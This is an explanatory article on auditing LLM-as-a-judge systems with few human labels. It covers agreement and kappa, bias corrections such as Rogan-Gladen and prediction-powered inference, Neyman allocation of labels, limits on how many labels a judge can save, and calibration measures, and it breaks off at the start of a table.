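# Auditing an LLM judge with few human labels, and using uncertainty to decide where to refine it

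## LLM judges, human labels and the questions an audit answers

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that evaluates the output of other models in place of a human. A developer writes a prompt containing the task, the output to grade and usually some criteria, and the model returns a verdict. In pass/fail judging, the verdict is whether one output meets a standard, for example whether a chatbot's reply follows the company's refund policy. In scoring, the verdict is a number, often from 1 to 5. In pairwise comparison, the judge receives two answers to the same request and picks the better one or declares a tie. Developers also use judges to provide training signals and label datasets (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025, *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*).

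LLM judges are attractive because they are cheap and fast. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared five models from 2024 and 2025 as judges, and its best configurations cost between 0.1 and 1.5 cents per comparison. At that rate a judge can grade every output, while a human expert might grade a few hundred. Researchers have adopted LLM judges quickly. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 3,334 conference papers on text generation and found LLM judges in under 1% of those from before 2023 and 46% of those from 2025. Human evaluation appeared in 43% of the 2025 papers.

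LLM judges have systematic biases. Soumik measured several by building pairs of equally good answers and counting which answers each judge preferred. Formatting had the largest effect. Four of the five judges strongly preferred text with headings and bullet points to plain prose with the same content; on a subset of 30 pairs they chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average. Length bias varied by model: three judges favoured longer answers, one favoured shorter ones and one was nearly neutral. Position bias, a preference for whichever answer comes first, had been a major worry in earlier research but had almost disappeared. Models also tend to favour text from their own family, which is called self-preference. Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*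 that a judge that shares training data with the model under evaluation also shares its gaps in knowledge, and will pass errors that neither model can recognise. Newer judges may have different biases, so these findings are more useful as a list of biases to check for than as a description of any judge in use today.

### An audit of 100 items

An audit checks a judge's verdicts against human labels to learn how far and where people can trust the judge. A human label is a person's decision on an item the judge has also assessed, and the label budget is the number of labels the auditor can collect. Suppose a judge has passed or failed several thousand chatbot replies. The auditor draws 100 of them at random, and a qualified person passes or fails each one without seeing the judge's verdict.

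| | Human passes | Human fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 78 | 12 | 90 |
| Judge fails | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Total | 81 | 19 | 100 |

Agreement is the share of items on which the judge and the human give the same verdict, here 78 + 7 = 85 out of 100. Another random sample of 100 items would probably have given a slightly different figure. A standard 95% confidence interval for a proportion (Wilson's) runs from about 77% to 91%, so the judge's true agreement rate could plausibly be as high as 90% or below 80%.

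Some of that agreement is luck. Two graders who both pass nearly everything will often coincide even if neither reads the replies. The judge passes 90% of items and the person 81%, so if their verdicts had nothing to do with each other, both would pass an item 0.90 × 0.81 = 72.9% of the time and both would fail it 0.10 × 0.19 = 1.9% of the time. That makes 74.8% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa, the usual chance-corrected measure, asks how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the judge has covered:

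κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.748) / (1 − 0.748) ≈ 0.40

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the customary scale, on which values from 0.21 to 0.40 count as "fair", up to 0.60 as "moderate" and up to 0.80 as "substantial". This judge is on the border between fair and moderate. For judges that give scores, researchers often report correlation instead, which can mislead. In an example from the paper, a judge that marks every answer a little too harshly has a correlation of 0.95 with the human ratings but a kappa of only 0.45.

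The most worrying result in the table is that the judge caught only 7 of the 19 replies the person failed, or 37%. With so few failures, the interval is very wide, from about 19% to 59%. A judge that passed every reply unread would have agreed with the person on 81 items, four fewer than the real one, and had a kappa of zero. If the judge is meant to stop bad replies from reaching customers, the 12 it let through matter much more than its 85% agreement with the person.

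Current models show the same pattern on real data. In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, Tang and Qu (2026) had three LLMs check a grammar benchmark in which each item pairs an acceptable sentence with an unacceptable one. About 20 people had judged each of 348 English pairs. For 19 pairs, the benchmark's label was doubtful because no more than half of the people chose the sentence it counts as correct. When the LLMs had to choose a sentence, they agreed with the human majority on 94% to 95% of pairs, slightly more often than a panel of five people did, but they flagged only 9% to 20% of the doubtful labels. One person working alone flagged 47% of them but agreed with the majority on only 87% of pairs, because a lone person also raises many false alarms. The gap was much narrower in Quebec French, where the LLMs flagged 38% to 46% of 112 doubtful labels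 and a single person flagged half. The size of the problem therefore varies a good deal, but high agreement does not guarantee that a judge finds the failures.

### Three uses of a human label

An auditor can use human labels to decide whether the judge is good enough to use, to correct results computed from its verdicts, or to find out where to improve it. The table above helps with all three to some extent. When labels are few, the auditor's purpose matters because the best items to label are different for each.

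To decide whether the judge is good enough, the auditor needs items that resemble the judge's actual workload. A random sample will do, but stratified sampling works better if failures are rare. The auditor divides the items into groups, for instance by judge score, samples within each group so that the sample contains enough failures to analyze, and then weights the results by group size. Some items also need labels from more than one person, for reasons explained below. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) says that researchers often instead collect expert ratings on convenient items, check that agreement clears some threshold, and then discard the ratings and rely on the judge alone.

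Kim would rather keep them, as the quantity the study is trying to estimate. In the table, the judge passes 90% of replies and the person 81%, so a pass rate computed from the judge's verdicts is about nine points too high. The auditor can use the human labels to remove that error, with formulas that the next section explains. This use requires the auditor to select items for human review at random, with probabilities that the auditor sets and records, and to give every item some chance of selection. The corrected result is then valid even when the judge is poor. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tested one such method on judges with a deliberate bias, judges with strongly correlated errors, and judges that all failed together on about 8% of items. Its inferences stayed valid in each case because validity came from the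 randomised human audits. The quality of the judges affected only how many labels the method needed.

The probabilities need not be equal. Kim considers two groups of 500 items, one where the judge's ratings predict human ratings well (a squared correlation of 0.8) and one where they predict them poorly (0.3). The design that matches the precision of 200 human ratings with the fewest labels takes 33 from the predictable group and 61 from the other. The predictable group still needs labels because the auditor has to keep checking that it is predictable.

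To improve the judge, an auditor needs to find its mistakes, especially those that share a cause. Random sampling finds them slowly. In the table, 100 labels turned up only 15 disagreements. An auditor who could guess which of the judge's passes were doubtful would find the missed failures much faster, and doesn't need a representative sample for this purpose. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), a person relabelled 521 fields from bibliographic entries that an LLM judge had graded, and disagreed with the judge on 102. Two patterns accounted for most of the disagreements. The judge marked related types of entry as outright mismatches where the person allowed a partial match, and it was similarly strict when one entry gave the identifier of a preprint and the other that of the published version. A developer can fix both with two sentences in the prompt,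 but could not have worked out what to write from a kappa of 0.67 alone.

Labels collected for one purpose can give misleading results when used for another. If an auditor checks the 100 most doubtful verdicts and half prove wrong, the 50% agreement rate can't be taken as the judge's overall rate, because the verdicts were chosen for looking doubtful.

### When people disagree with each other

So far we have treated the person's label as the right answer. But on many tasks a second qualified person would have given a different label, so it makes little sense to require a judge to agree with people far more closely than they agree with each other.

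A validation from September 2026 shows how useful this comparison is and how it can go wrong. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) studied what 14 models do when a user disputes their answer, and used an LLM judge to classify 32,340 replies. One expert labelled 320 of the replies, and a second independently labelled 100 of those. One question was whether the model had maintained, softened, dropped or replaced its original claim. On this question, the judge and the expert reached a kappa of 0.52, close to the 0.54 between the two experts, so the judge did better than its mediocre kappa alone would suggest.

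On the 69 items where the two experts agreed, which should have been the easy ones, the judge matched them only 31 times (44.9%). The similar kappas therefore don't show that the judge is about as good as a second expert. When Alnasser and colleagues merged the four categories into two (kept or dropped), the match rose to 85.2%, so the judge could mostly tell whether a model had given way but was bad at telling how far. The two kappas were also calculated on different sets of items, and the shared replies must have been harder for the judge than the rest. It can have agreed with the first expert on at most 62 of the 100 shared replies (the 31 matches plus the 31 replies on which the experts differed), compared with 71% over all 320. Raters with similar kappas can make quite different mistakes, and the easiest safeguard is to look separately at the items on which people are unanimous.

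How much people agree with each other depends on the task. In Han and colleagues' study, trained annotators compared answers with a reference answer, and the average kappa between two annotators was 0.80. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed a benchmark in which nine students rated the readability of code. The students' chance-corrected agreement was 0.23 by Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that handles many raters and ordered scales. A judge can exceed the level of agreement between people. One that always gave the majority verdict would agree with individuals more often than they agree with each other. In one medical evaluation that Li and colleagues cite, a panel of LLMs agreed with clinicians slightly better than the clinicians agreed among themselves, 0.47 against 0.43.

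Claims that an LLM judge beats people need care because the usual comparison favours the judge. Researchers tend to score the judge against the median of several human ratings but score people against other individuals. The median is an easier target because it smooths out individual quirks. He et al. instead compared each human rater with the median of the others. In this fairer comparison, the best judges from three published software-engineering studies all fell below the human baseline overall, and switching to Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.5 did not consistently improve the results.

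Two papers turn the comparison into a formal test. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a judge passes if it does at least as well as most of the individual annotators, with a margin allowed for its lower cost. A successor, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), replaces one label in each small panel of human labels with the judge's and checks that agreement within the panels does not fall by more than a set margin. Across 20 datasets, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset (35%) with the default prompt, and in 95 (47%) when each judge had its best prompt. The results depended mostly on the dataset, which is a good reason not to rely on a validation done on someone else's data.

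None of these tests can catch a mistake that the judge shares with the human annotators. Human labels contain mistakes, and *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that error rates an auditor estimates from imperfect labels measure the judge's agreement with the annotator, which may differ from its accuracy. Often the instructions are at fault. Chehbouni and colleagues examined later papers that used one popular summarisation benchmark to validate judges, and found that some had changed the definition of "fluency" or left it out, so the judge and the original annotators were answering different questions.

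### How often researchers check

In the survey by Yang and colleagues, 679 text-generation papers used an LLM judge, and 254 of them (37%) explicitly validated it against human judgments. Another 179 had both judge verdicts and human ratings but never compared them, although about three quarters of these used at least one criterion for both. Validation tended to focus on overall quality. On narrower criteria such as fluency and coherence, the median correlation between judge and human ratings was around 0.4 or lower.

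Healthcare studies do not look much better. Li and colleagues reviewed 49 of them and found that 13 used no human experts, while the median among the others was three. Thirty-six of the 49 did not test for any bias. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reports a more encouraging figure, with 23 of 33 papers comparing the judge with human or reference labels in at least one language. However, that language is not always the one in which the judge's accuracy is in doubt. One team built a judge for dialogues in five languages but compared it with human judgments only in English, where it was least likely to fail.

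Some checks are thorough. For *SciIntBench* (2026), a benchmark of how models handle requests that breach research integrity, three people independently labelled 1,000 responses, 200 for each of the five ways of framing a request. The two LLM judges agreed with the human majority on about 91% of the responses, with kappas of 0.86 and 0.87. Because the sample covered every framing, the check also showed that agreement was lowest on covert requests, both among people and between people and judges.

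### Confidence, and the loop of an audit

Most auditors can't afford a thousand human labels, so they need some indication of which verdicts a person should check. The obvious one is the judge's confidence, meaning any number that estimates how likely a verdict is to be right. An auditor can get this number by asking the model for a percentage, reading the probability it assigns to the word "pass", or running it ten times on the same case and counting how often the verdict stays the same.

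A judge is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often people agree with it, so that people agree with 80% of the verdicts it gives at 80% confidence, 60% of those at 60%, and so on. To direct an audit, its confidence must also differ between right and wrong verdicts. If the judge in the table gave 85% confidence to all 100 verdicts, it would be perfectly calibrated on that sample, but the auditor would not know which 15 to check.

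An LLM judge's low confidence can come from human disagreement or from judge ignorance. Ten experienced support staff might split five to five over whether a correct but curt chatbot reply passes. This is human disagreement, which statisticians call aleatoric uncertainty, and more labels measure it but do not remove it. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) calls such rating tasks "indeterminate" because more than one rating can be correct. By contrast, all ten staff would fail a reply that promises a refund after 40 days when the company allows 30, but the judge might have low confidence because its prompt omits the 30-day rule. This is judge ignorance, or epistemic uncertainty. The judge lacks information about how people would rate the reply, and more labels reduce that uncertainty. The judge might report 50% confidence for both replies, but one label is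 more useful on the refund reply, where it exposes the missing rule, than on the curt one, where it could as easily be a pass as a fail. Later sections describe experiments that try to tell the two causes apart.

With these pieces in place, an audit that leads to changes in the judge runs as a loop:

1. The judge grades all the items and, if possible, attaches a confidence to each verdict.
2. The auditor chooses items for review, some at random for measurement and some because a signal suggests that the judge is wrong.
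3. People label the chosen items without seeing the judge's verdicts, and at least two people label some of them.
4. The auditor sorts the disagreements. The judge may have made a mistake, the person may have slipped, the criterion may be ambiguous, or the item may simply divide people.
5. The developer refines the judge by changing its prompt, examples, weights or final verdicts. An ambiguous criterion needs rewriting for the human labellers too.
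6. The auditor retests the new version on human-labelled items that played no part in steps 4 and 5.

Some methods automate parts of an audit. *AURA* (2026), for example, revises the level of trust in the judge during the audit and sends selected verdicts to people as evidence accumulates.

Step 6 is the easiest to skip when labels are scarce. Suppose the developer reads the 12 replies that the judge wrongly passed and adds instructions that catch every one of them. Agreement on the same 100 items rises from 85% to 97%. It would rise this much even if the instructions made no difference, or made the judge worse, on the thousands of replies that no person has read. The auditor therefore starts by setting aside some labelled items as a held-out test set, which nobody uses to choose or tune the judge. This leaves fewer labels for finding mistakes. The test set also becomes less reliable with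 reuse, because a developer who tries ten prompts and keeps the one that scores best on it has begun tuning the judge to those items.

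## What statistical theory says a few human labels can establish

To measure a judge's bias, an auditor needs evidence from outside the judge, which a few trusted human labels can supply. If a judge passes 93% of replies, perhaps 93% are good, or perhaps 80% are good and the judge is lenient. Another 10,000 verdicts would fit both explanations equally well. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) proves a version of this for pairwise comparison. When longer answers keep winning, the comparisons carry no information about whether those answers are better or the judge favours length. On 48 sets of real verdicts, every split between quality and bias fitted the data equally well, even with 26 times as many comparisons.

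*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a judge with 85% agreement can still overstate or understate a pass rate by as much as 15 points if all its mistakes run the same way. Because this bias can differ between models, 85% agreement on each of two models guarantees a correct ranking only if their true pass rates are more than 30 points apart. The judge in the 100-item table above has 85% agreement and overstates the pass rate by 9 points.

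### Correcting a pass rate from the judge's error rates

The oldest correction comes from medical testing, where Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978. It needs two numbers from the labelled sample. Sensitivity is the share of good replies that the judge passes, here 78 of 81, or 96.3%. Specificity is the share of bad replies that the judge fails, here 7 of 19, or 36.8%. The judge's passes consist of good replies it rightly passed and bad replies it wrongly passed, so

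judge's pass rate = sensitivity × true pass rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true pass rate)

Solving for the true pass rate gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

true pass rate = (judge's pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge grades several thousand replies and passes 93% of them. The corrected pass rate is (0.93 + 0.368 − 1) / (0.963 + 0.368 − 1) = 0.298 / 0.331, or about 90%.

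This figure is fragile because dividing by 0.331 triples any error in the numerator. A one-point change in the judge's pass rate therefore moves the corrected rate by three points. The sensitivity estimate matters as much. The judge wrongly failed 3 of the 81 good replies. If it had wrongly failed 5, the corrected rate would have been 97%, and if it had failed only 1, 84%. If a judge guesses at random, its sensitivity and specificity sum to 1, so the denominator is zero and the corrected rate is undefined.

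Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected rate. It adds up the uncertainty in the judge's pass rate, the sensitivity and the specificity, then divides the total by the square of that same denominator. In the example, the standard error comes to about 6.6 points even if the pool is so large that the judge's pass rate has no sampling error. A simple 95% interval would run from 77% to beyond 100%. (Lee and colleagues adjust the interval for small samples and cut it off at 100%.)

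They also show how to divide the labels between good and bad replies to shorten the interval. When the judge is fairly accurate, the best ratio of bad to good replies is roughly

(1 / judge's pass rate − 1) × √(judge's error rate on bad replies / its error rate on good ones)

If a judge passes half of the items and errs on 30% of bad replies and 10% of good ones, the auditor wants to label about 1.7 bad replies for every good one. But nobody knows which replies are bad until a person labels them. An auditor who looks for bad replies among those the judge failed will find many, all of which the judge caught, so the specificity estimate will be far too high.

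### Adding back the average mistake

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't use sensitivity or specificity. The auditor takes the judge's average over the whole pool and adds the average difference between human and judge on the labelled items:

corrected rate = judge's pass rate in the pool + (human pass rate − judge's pass rate) in the labelled sample

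In the example, the estimate is 93% + (81% − 90%) = 84%. If the labelled items are a random sample of the pool, this estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is, though a useless judge adds noise.

It can add more noise than it removes, so a later version, PPI++, introduces a weight λ for how far to trust the judge:

corrected rate = human pass rate in the sample + λ × (judge's pass rate in the pool − judge's pass rate in the sample)

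The tuned estimate equals the formula above at λ = 1 and uses only the human labels at λ = 0. For pass/fail verdicts and a large pool, the best λ is the human pass rate among replies the judge passed minus the human pass rate among replies it failed. In the table, people passed 78 of the 90 replies that the judge passed (87%) and 3 of the 10 that it failed (30%), so λ is 0.57. The judge's pass rate is 3 points higher in the pool than in the sample, so the tuned estimate is 81% + 0.57 × 3 points = 82.7%.

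The same 100 labels have now produced four estimates:

| Method | Estimated pass rate | Standard error | Survives a change in the true pass rate after labelling? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 81% | 3.9 points | No |
| Rogan-Gladen | 90% | 6.6 points | Yes, if sensitivity and specificity stay the same |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | 84% | 3.8 points | No |
| Prediction-powered, tuned λ | 82.7% | 3.5 points | No |

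### When each correction wins

If the labelled items are a random sample of the pool, the auditor should use the tuned estimate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in large samples, even untuned prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen for every imperfect judge that does better than chance. For pass/fail verdicts, it also shows that tuning λ gives the lowest variance any well-behaved method can reach without further information about the items. Rogan-Gladen does worse because it uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates, leaving out the direct evidence that a person passed 81 of 100 randomly chosen replies. With a tenth of a set of real chatbot comparisons labelled, the paper found Rogan-Gladen intervals about three times as wide as the tuned ones.

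With scores from 1 to 5, a single λ may not be enough, because people may not treat the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5. Chen and colleagues instead estimate the average human rating at each judge score. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of correction to rankings of several models and shows which comparisons people should label on a fixed budget.

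Rogan-Gladen works better than prediction-powered inference when the labels come from a different population of replies. Suppose the 100 labels date from last month, and the developer has since improved the chatbot. The judge still passes 96.3% of good replies and 63.2% of bad ones, but fewer replies are bad. The true pass rate is now about 90%, which Rogan-Gladen estimates correctly, and the judge overstates it by only 3 points. Prediction-powered inference would still subtract last month's 9 points and give 84%. Lee and colleagues compare five estimators and show that only Rogan-Gladen stays nearly unbiased under such a shift. A small bias remains because the error rates are themselves estimates.

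However, their assumption that the judge's error rates stay fixed is strong. The improved chatbot might make subtler mistakes, or write longer answers that the judge rates more highly. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's true- and false-positive rates into the estimate and lets them vary between groups of items, which helps only if the auditor knows which groups matter. An auditor who can get new labels from the current pool is better off drawing them at random and using the tuned estimate. An auditor comparing two chatbots needs labels on replies from both, because the judge's error rates may differ between them.

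The Rogan-Gladen correction can also be less precise than using the human labels alone. Lee and colleagues consider a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity and unlimited items to grade. If both are below about 85%, the correction is less precise at every pass rate. If both are 90%, it helps only when the true pass rate is between 17% and 83%, and many deployed systems have pass rates above 83%. The tuned estimate doesn't have this problem in large samples, because λ shrinks towards zero when the judge is uninformative.

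### Spending more labels where the judge is unsure

The methods so far estimate how good the chatbot's replies are. An auditor may instead want to know how often the judge agrees with people, and the judge's confidence can help estimate this. Suppose a judge has given 1,000 verdicts and was confident in 800 of them and unsure about 200. People agree with 95% of the confident verdicts and 60% of the unsure ones, but the auditor doesn't know these rates. True agreement is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60% = 88%, so the judge has made 120 errors, 40 in confident verdicts and 80 in unsure ones.

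With 100 labels drawn at random, the standard error of the agreement rate is √(0.88 × 0.12 / 100), or 3.25 points. (This and the figures below ignore the finite-pool correction, a small gain in precision from labelling a tenth of the pool.) Some of that error comes from chance in how many unsure verdicts end up in the sample. Stratified sampling, here with 80 confident and 20 unsure verdicts, removes this part:

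estimated agreement = 0.8 × agreement among confident verdicts + 0.2 × agreement among unsure verdicts

The variance of this stratified mean is the sum over the groups of (group's share of the pool)² × a(1 − a) / (number of labels in the group), where a is the group's agreement rate. Allocating labels in proportion to group size lowers the standard error to 2.93 points.

The auditor can do better by labelling a larger fraction of the group whose outcomes vary more. In 1934 the statistician Jerzy Neyman showed that the estimate's variance is smallest when each group's share of the labels is proportional to its size times its standard deviation. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome is √(a(1 − a)), which is 0.218 for the confident verdicts and 0.490 for the unsure ones. Multiplying by the group sizes, 800 and 200, gives 174 and 98, so Neyman allocation puts 64 labels on confident verdicts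 and 36 on unsure ones. The standard error is then 2.72 points. Random sampling would need 142 labels to match it.

| Labels on confident / unsure verdicts | Standard error | Errors found, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw, about 80 / 20 | 3.25 points | 12 |
| Proportional, 80 / 20 | 2.93 points | 12 |
| Neyman, 64 / 36 | 2.72 points | 18 |
| 50 / 50 | 2.83 points | 23 |
| 20 / 80 | 4.05 points | 33 |
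| 0 / 100 | No valid estimate | 40 |

The auditor has to guess the agreement rates before choosing an allocation, but a rough guess is enough, because even an even split worsens the estimate by only a tenth of a point. Putting too many labels on the unsure verdicts does more harm. With 80 labels there, the estimate is worse than with simple random sampling, because only 20 labels are left to represent 800 verdicts.

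Labelling only unsure verdicts finds the most errors, but it doesn't measure how often people agree with the confident ones. If people agreed with 80% of the confident verdicts instead of 95%, overall agreement would fall from 88% to 76%, but agreement on the unsure verdicts would still be 60%. Even labelling all 200 unsure verdicts would find only 80 of the 120 errors. The other 40 are among the confident verdicts, and they may matter most to a developer because the judge's uncertainty doesn't flag them.

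A handful of human labels gives little reassurance about the confident group. If 20 random confident verdicts all turn out right, the error rate in that group could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence), or about 111 errors among the 800. If 64 all turn out right, the upper limit falls below 5%.

### Weights for unequal chances

Even the best of these designs needs reweighting. Unsure verdicts make up 36% of the Neyman sample but only 20% of the pool, so a plain average of the sample would be (64 × 95% + 36 × 60%) / 100 = 82.4%, more than five points too low. Each confident verdict had a 64 in 800 chance of selection, or 8%, so each confident label represents 12.5 verdicts. Each unsure verdict had an 18% chance, so its label represents about 5.6. Weighting each label by the inverse of its selection probability brings the average back to 88%.

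With this inverse-probability weighting, the auditor can do without groups altogether and give each verdict its own chance of selection. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, combine the idea with prediction-powered inference. The auditor first predicts the outcome for every item, then labels some items with probabilities that depend on how uncertain the predictions are, and computes the average over all items of

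prediction + (label − prediction) / probability of selection

where the second term is zero for items without a label. In an audit of agreement, the prediction would be the chance that a person agrees with the verdict, perhaps 0.95 or 0.60. The estimate is right on average even if the predictions are wrong, because the randomly chosen labels correct them.

Good predictions and well-chosen probabilities make it precise. Brawand, Peterson and colleagues (2026), in *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, write out the variance, whose controllable part is the average over items of

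expected squared error of the prediction × (1 / probability of selection − 1)

For a fixed number of labels, this is smallest when each item's probability of selection is proportional to the square root of its expected squared error. If the predictions of 0.95 and 0.60 are accurate, the rule gives selection chances of 8% and 18% respectively, the same as Neyman allocation did. Brawand and colleagues also handle several judges with different prices, choosing which judges to run on each item as well as which items to label.

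The method can also fail when a verdict has a very small chance of selection. If a judge reports 99.9% confidence in a verdict, the auditor might give it a 0.5% chance of selection, so its label would stand for 200 verdicts. If the verdict were selected and the label showed it was wrong, that one label would lower the estimated agreement over 1,000 verdicts by about 20 points. The estimate is still correct on average over many repetitions, but the auditor runs the audit only once. If the chance of selection were zero, even the average would be wrong, which is why the theorem of Brawand and colleagues requires every item's selection probability to stay above some minimum.

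Several recent methods therefore limit how much uncertainty can affect which verdicts get labelled. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) traces the noise to extreme sampling probabilities and compromises between active and uniform sampling. In *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, Ma and Candès (2026) use the data to choose a labelling rule from a family of smooth rules. An auditor can apply a simple version without software. With 100 labels for 1,000 verdicts, the auditor can assign 50 of them uniformly at random, which gives every verdict at least a 5% chance of selection and ensures that no label counts for more than 20 verdicts.

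*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) estimates a large model's benchmark score from a few labelled answers, using a smaller model's uncertainty to choose which answers to label. Weighting each answer individually did no better than uniform sampling, because the small model was sometimes confident where the large one failed, and those answers got enormous weights. The paper therefore samples from groups of answers. All answers in a group have the same weight, so one surprising label distorts the estimate less. The estimate is unbiased for any grouping, however poor the uncertainty signal, as long as each group gets at least one label, though an auditor needs at least two per group to estimate the error. Because the confidence signal may be wrong, the method also adds 0.75 to each group's estimated standard deviation before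 dividing up the labels. In the 1,000-verdict example, this changes the split from 64 and 36 to about 76 and 24, and raises the standard error only slightly, from 2.72 to 2.83 points.

### How many labels a judge can save

All of these methods need human labels, and a judge can reduce the number only so far. When the labelled items are a uniform random sample, Dorner and colleagues prove that n labels combined with any number of pass/fail verdicts are worth at most

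n / (1 − ρ²)

labels used on their own, where ρ is the correlation between human and judge verdicts. The result covers every unbiased method that treats the judge as a black box, so no cleverer formula can get round it. In the 100-item table ρ² is 0.19, and the 100 labels are worth at most 123, despite 85% agreement.

Kim approaches the same limit from the planning side. In Kim's two-stage design, the judge rates all N items and people rate a random subset. To match the precision of n* human labels used alone, the number of human ratings has to be about

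n = N(1 − ρ²) / (N/n* − ρ²)

Suppose an auditor wants the precision of 200 human labels and ρ² is 0.7. People have to rate 93 of the items if the judge rates 400, or 65 if it rates 2,000. However many items the judge rates, people must rate at least 200 × (1 − 0.7) = 60. With the judge from the table, the auditor would need 164 human ratings even if the judge rated 5,000 replies. In Kim's calculations, dividing the items into groups by how well the judge predicts human ratings saves up to a further 12.9% when the groups differ greatly, but barely 2% when they differ moderately. The auditor has to estimate ρ² from a pilot study, and if that estimate is too high, the main study will be too small.

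Dorner and colleagues' main theorem concerns judges that are no better than the models they grade. If the judge's agreement with people is at least 50% but no higher than the graded model's true pass rate, then ρ² is at most one half, so the judge can at best double the value of the labels. An example close to the theorem's limit shows why. Suppose 5 of 100 replies are bad, and the judge catches all 5 but also fails 5 good ones. Its agreement is 95%, equal to the pass rate, but half of its fails are false alarms, and only people can tell which half. Here ρ² is 0.47 and 100 labels are worth 190. Most judges with 95% agreement would do worse, because they would also miss some bad replies. At the other extreme, a judge that passes a random 90% of replies from a model whose true pass rate is 90% has 82% agreement and no bias, but it saves no labels.

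Some audits don't meet the theorem's conditions. It assumes uniform random labelling. In the 1,000-verdict example, knowing which verdicts are confident can make 100 uniformly random labels worth at most 123, while Neyman allocation made 100 labels worth 142. The theorem also assumes that the judge gives plain pass/fail verdicts. Dorner and colleagues extend the limit of two to judges that report probabilities, under a matching condition, but only for tuned prediction-powered inference. Finally, when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, even a judge that is weaker than the model can agree with people more often than the model passes. A judge with the company's refund policy in its prompt may be in this position.

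Dorner and colleagues prove a more general limit that also covers judges better than the models they grade, as long as the model passes at least half the time. If the judge makes at least ε times as many mistakes as the model has failures, where ε is between 0 and 1, the human labels are worth at most 2/ε times their number. They could be worth up to four times their number if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model has failures, and up to twenty times if it makes a tenth as many.

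These are upper limits, and an ordinary judge falls well short of them. The table below compares them with n / (1 − ρ²) for a judge that is equally accurate on good and bad replies. Each entry shows how many labels one human label is worth.

| Graded model's true pass rate | 95% accurate judge: general limit | 95% accurate judge: actual best | 99% accurate judge: general limit | 99% accurate judge: actual best |
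|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 5.3 | 100 | 25 |
| 80% | 8 | 3.7 | 40 | 17 |
| 90% | 4 | 2.5 | 20 | 9.7 |
| 95% | 2 | 1.8 | 10 | 5.6 |
| 98% | 2 | 1.3 | 4 | 2.9 |

A strong judge can therefore remove the need for most human labels when it grades a weak model. This benefit shrinks as the graded model improves, even if the judge's accuracy stays the same, because the model's failures become rare relative to the judge's mistakes. For example, a 95% accurate judge is very useful for a chatbot that fails half the time, but it is nearly useless for one that fails 2% of the time, because the judge is wrong on 5% of the answers.

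Dorner and colleagues' experiments with models from 2024 are consistent with this. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the best possible factor exceeded two only when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. GPT-4 could not double the value of labels on Llama 3 70B's answers, even though it was the better model. When they split the exam into its 57 subjects, the factor exceeded two in six subjects with Claude judging the weaker GPT-4, and in one with Llama 3.1 405B as the judge. Judges have improved a great deal since then, but so have the models they grade, and the limit depends on the ratio of the judge's mistakes to the model's.

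Disagreement among people also limits how many human labels a judge can save. If on average one qualified person in ten dissents from the majority on each item, no judge can agree with individual labels more than 90% of the time. For a model with a true pass rate of 80%, the judge then appears to make at least half as many mistakes as the model has failures, and one label used with the judge can never be worth more than four used without it.

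## Measurements of whether a judge's confidence predicts its errors

In the 1,000-verdict example, people agreed with 95% of the judge's confident verdicts and 60% of its unsure ones. Some real judges' confidence predicts their errors about this well. Others are just as confident when they are wrong as when they are right, so using their confidence to choose which verdicts to check works no better than choosing at random. How well confidence predicts errors depends on the judge, the task and how the auditor measures confidence.

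### Calibration and ranking

Researchers usually measure calibration by the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort verdicts into bins by confidence, find the gap in each bin between average confidence and the rate at which people agree, and average the gaps:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of verdicts in the bin) × |agreement rate − average confidence|

The Brier score is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if a person agrees with the verdict and 0 if not. It penalises both poor calibration and a failure to separate right verdicts from wrong ones. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking scores 1, and random ranking scores 0.5 on average.

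Suppose the judge in the example could report its confidence in three different ways:

| Confidence on the 800 verdicts / on the 200 | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
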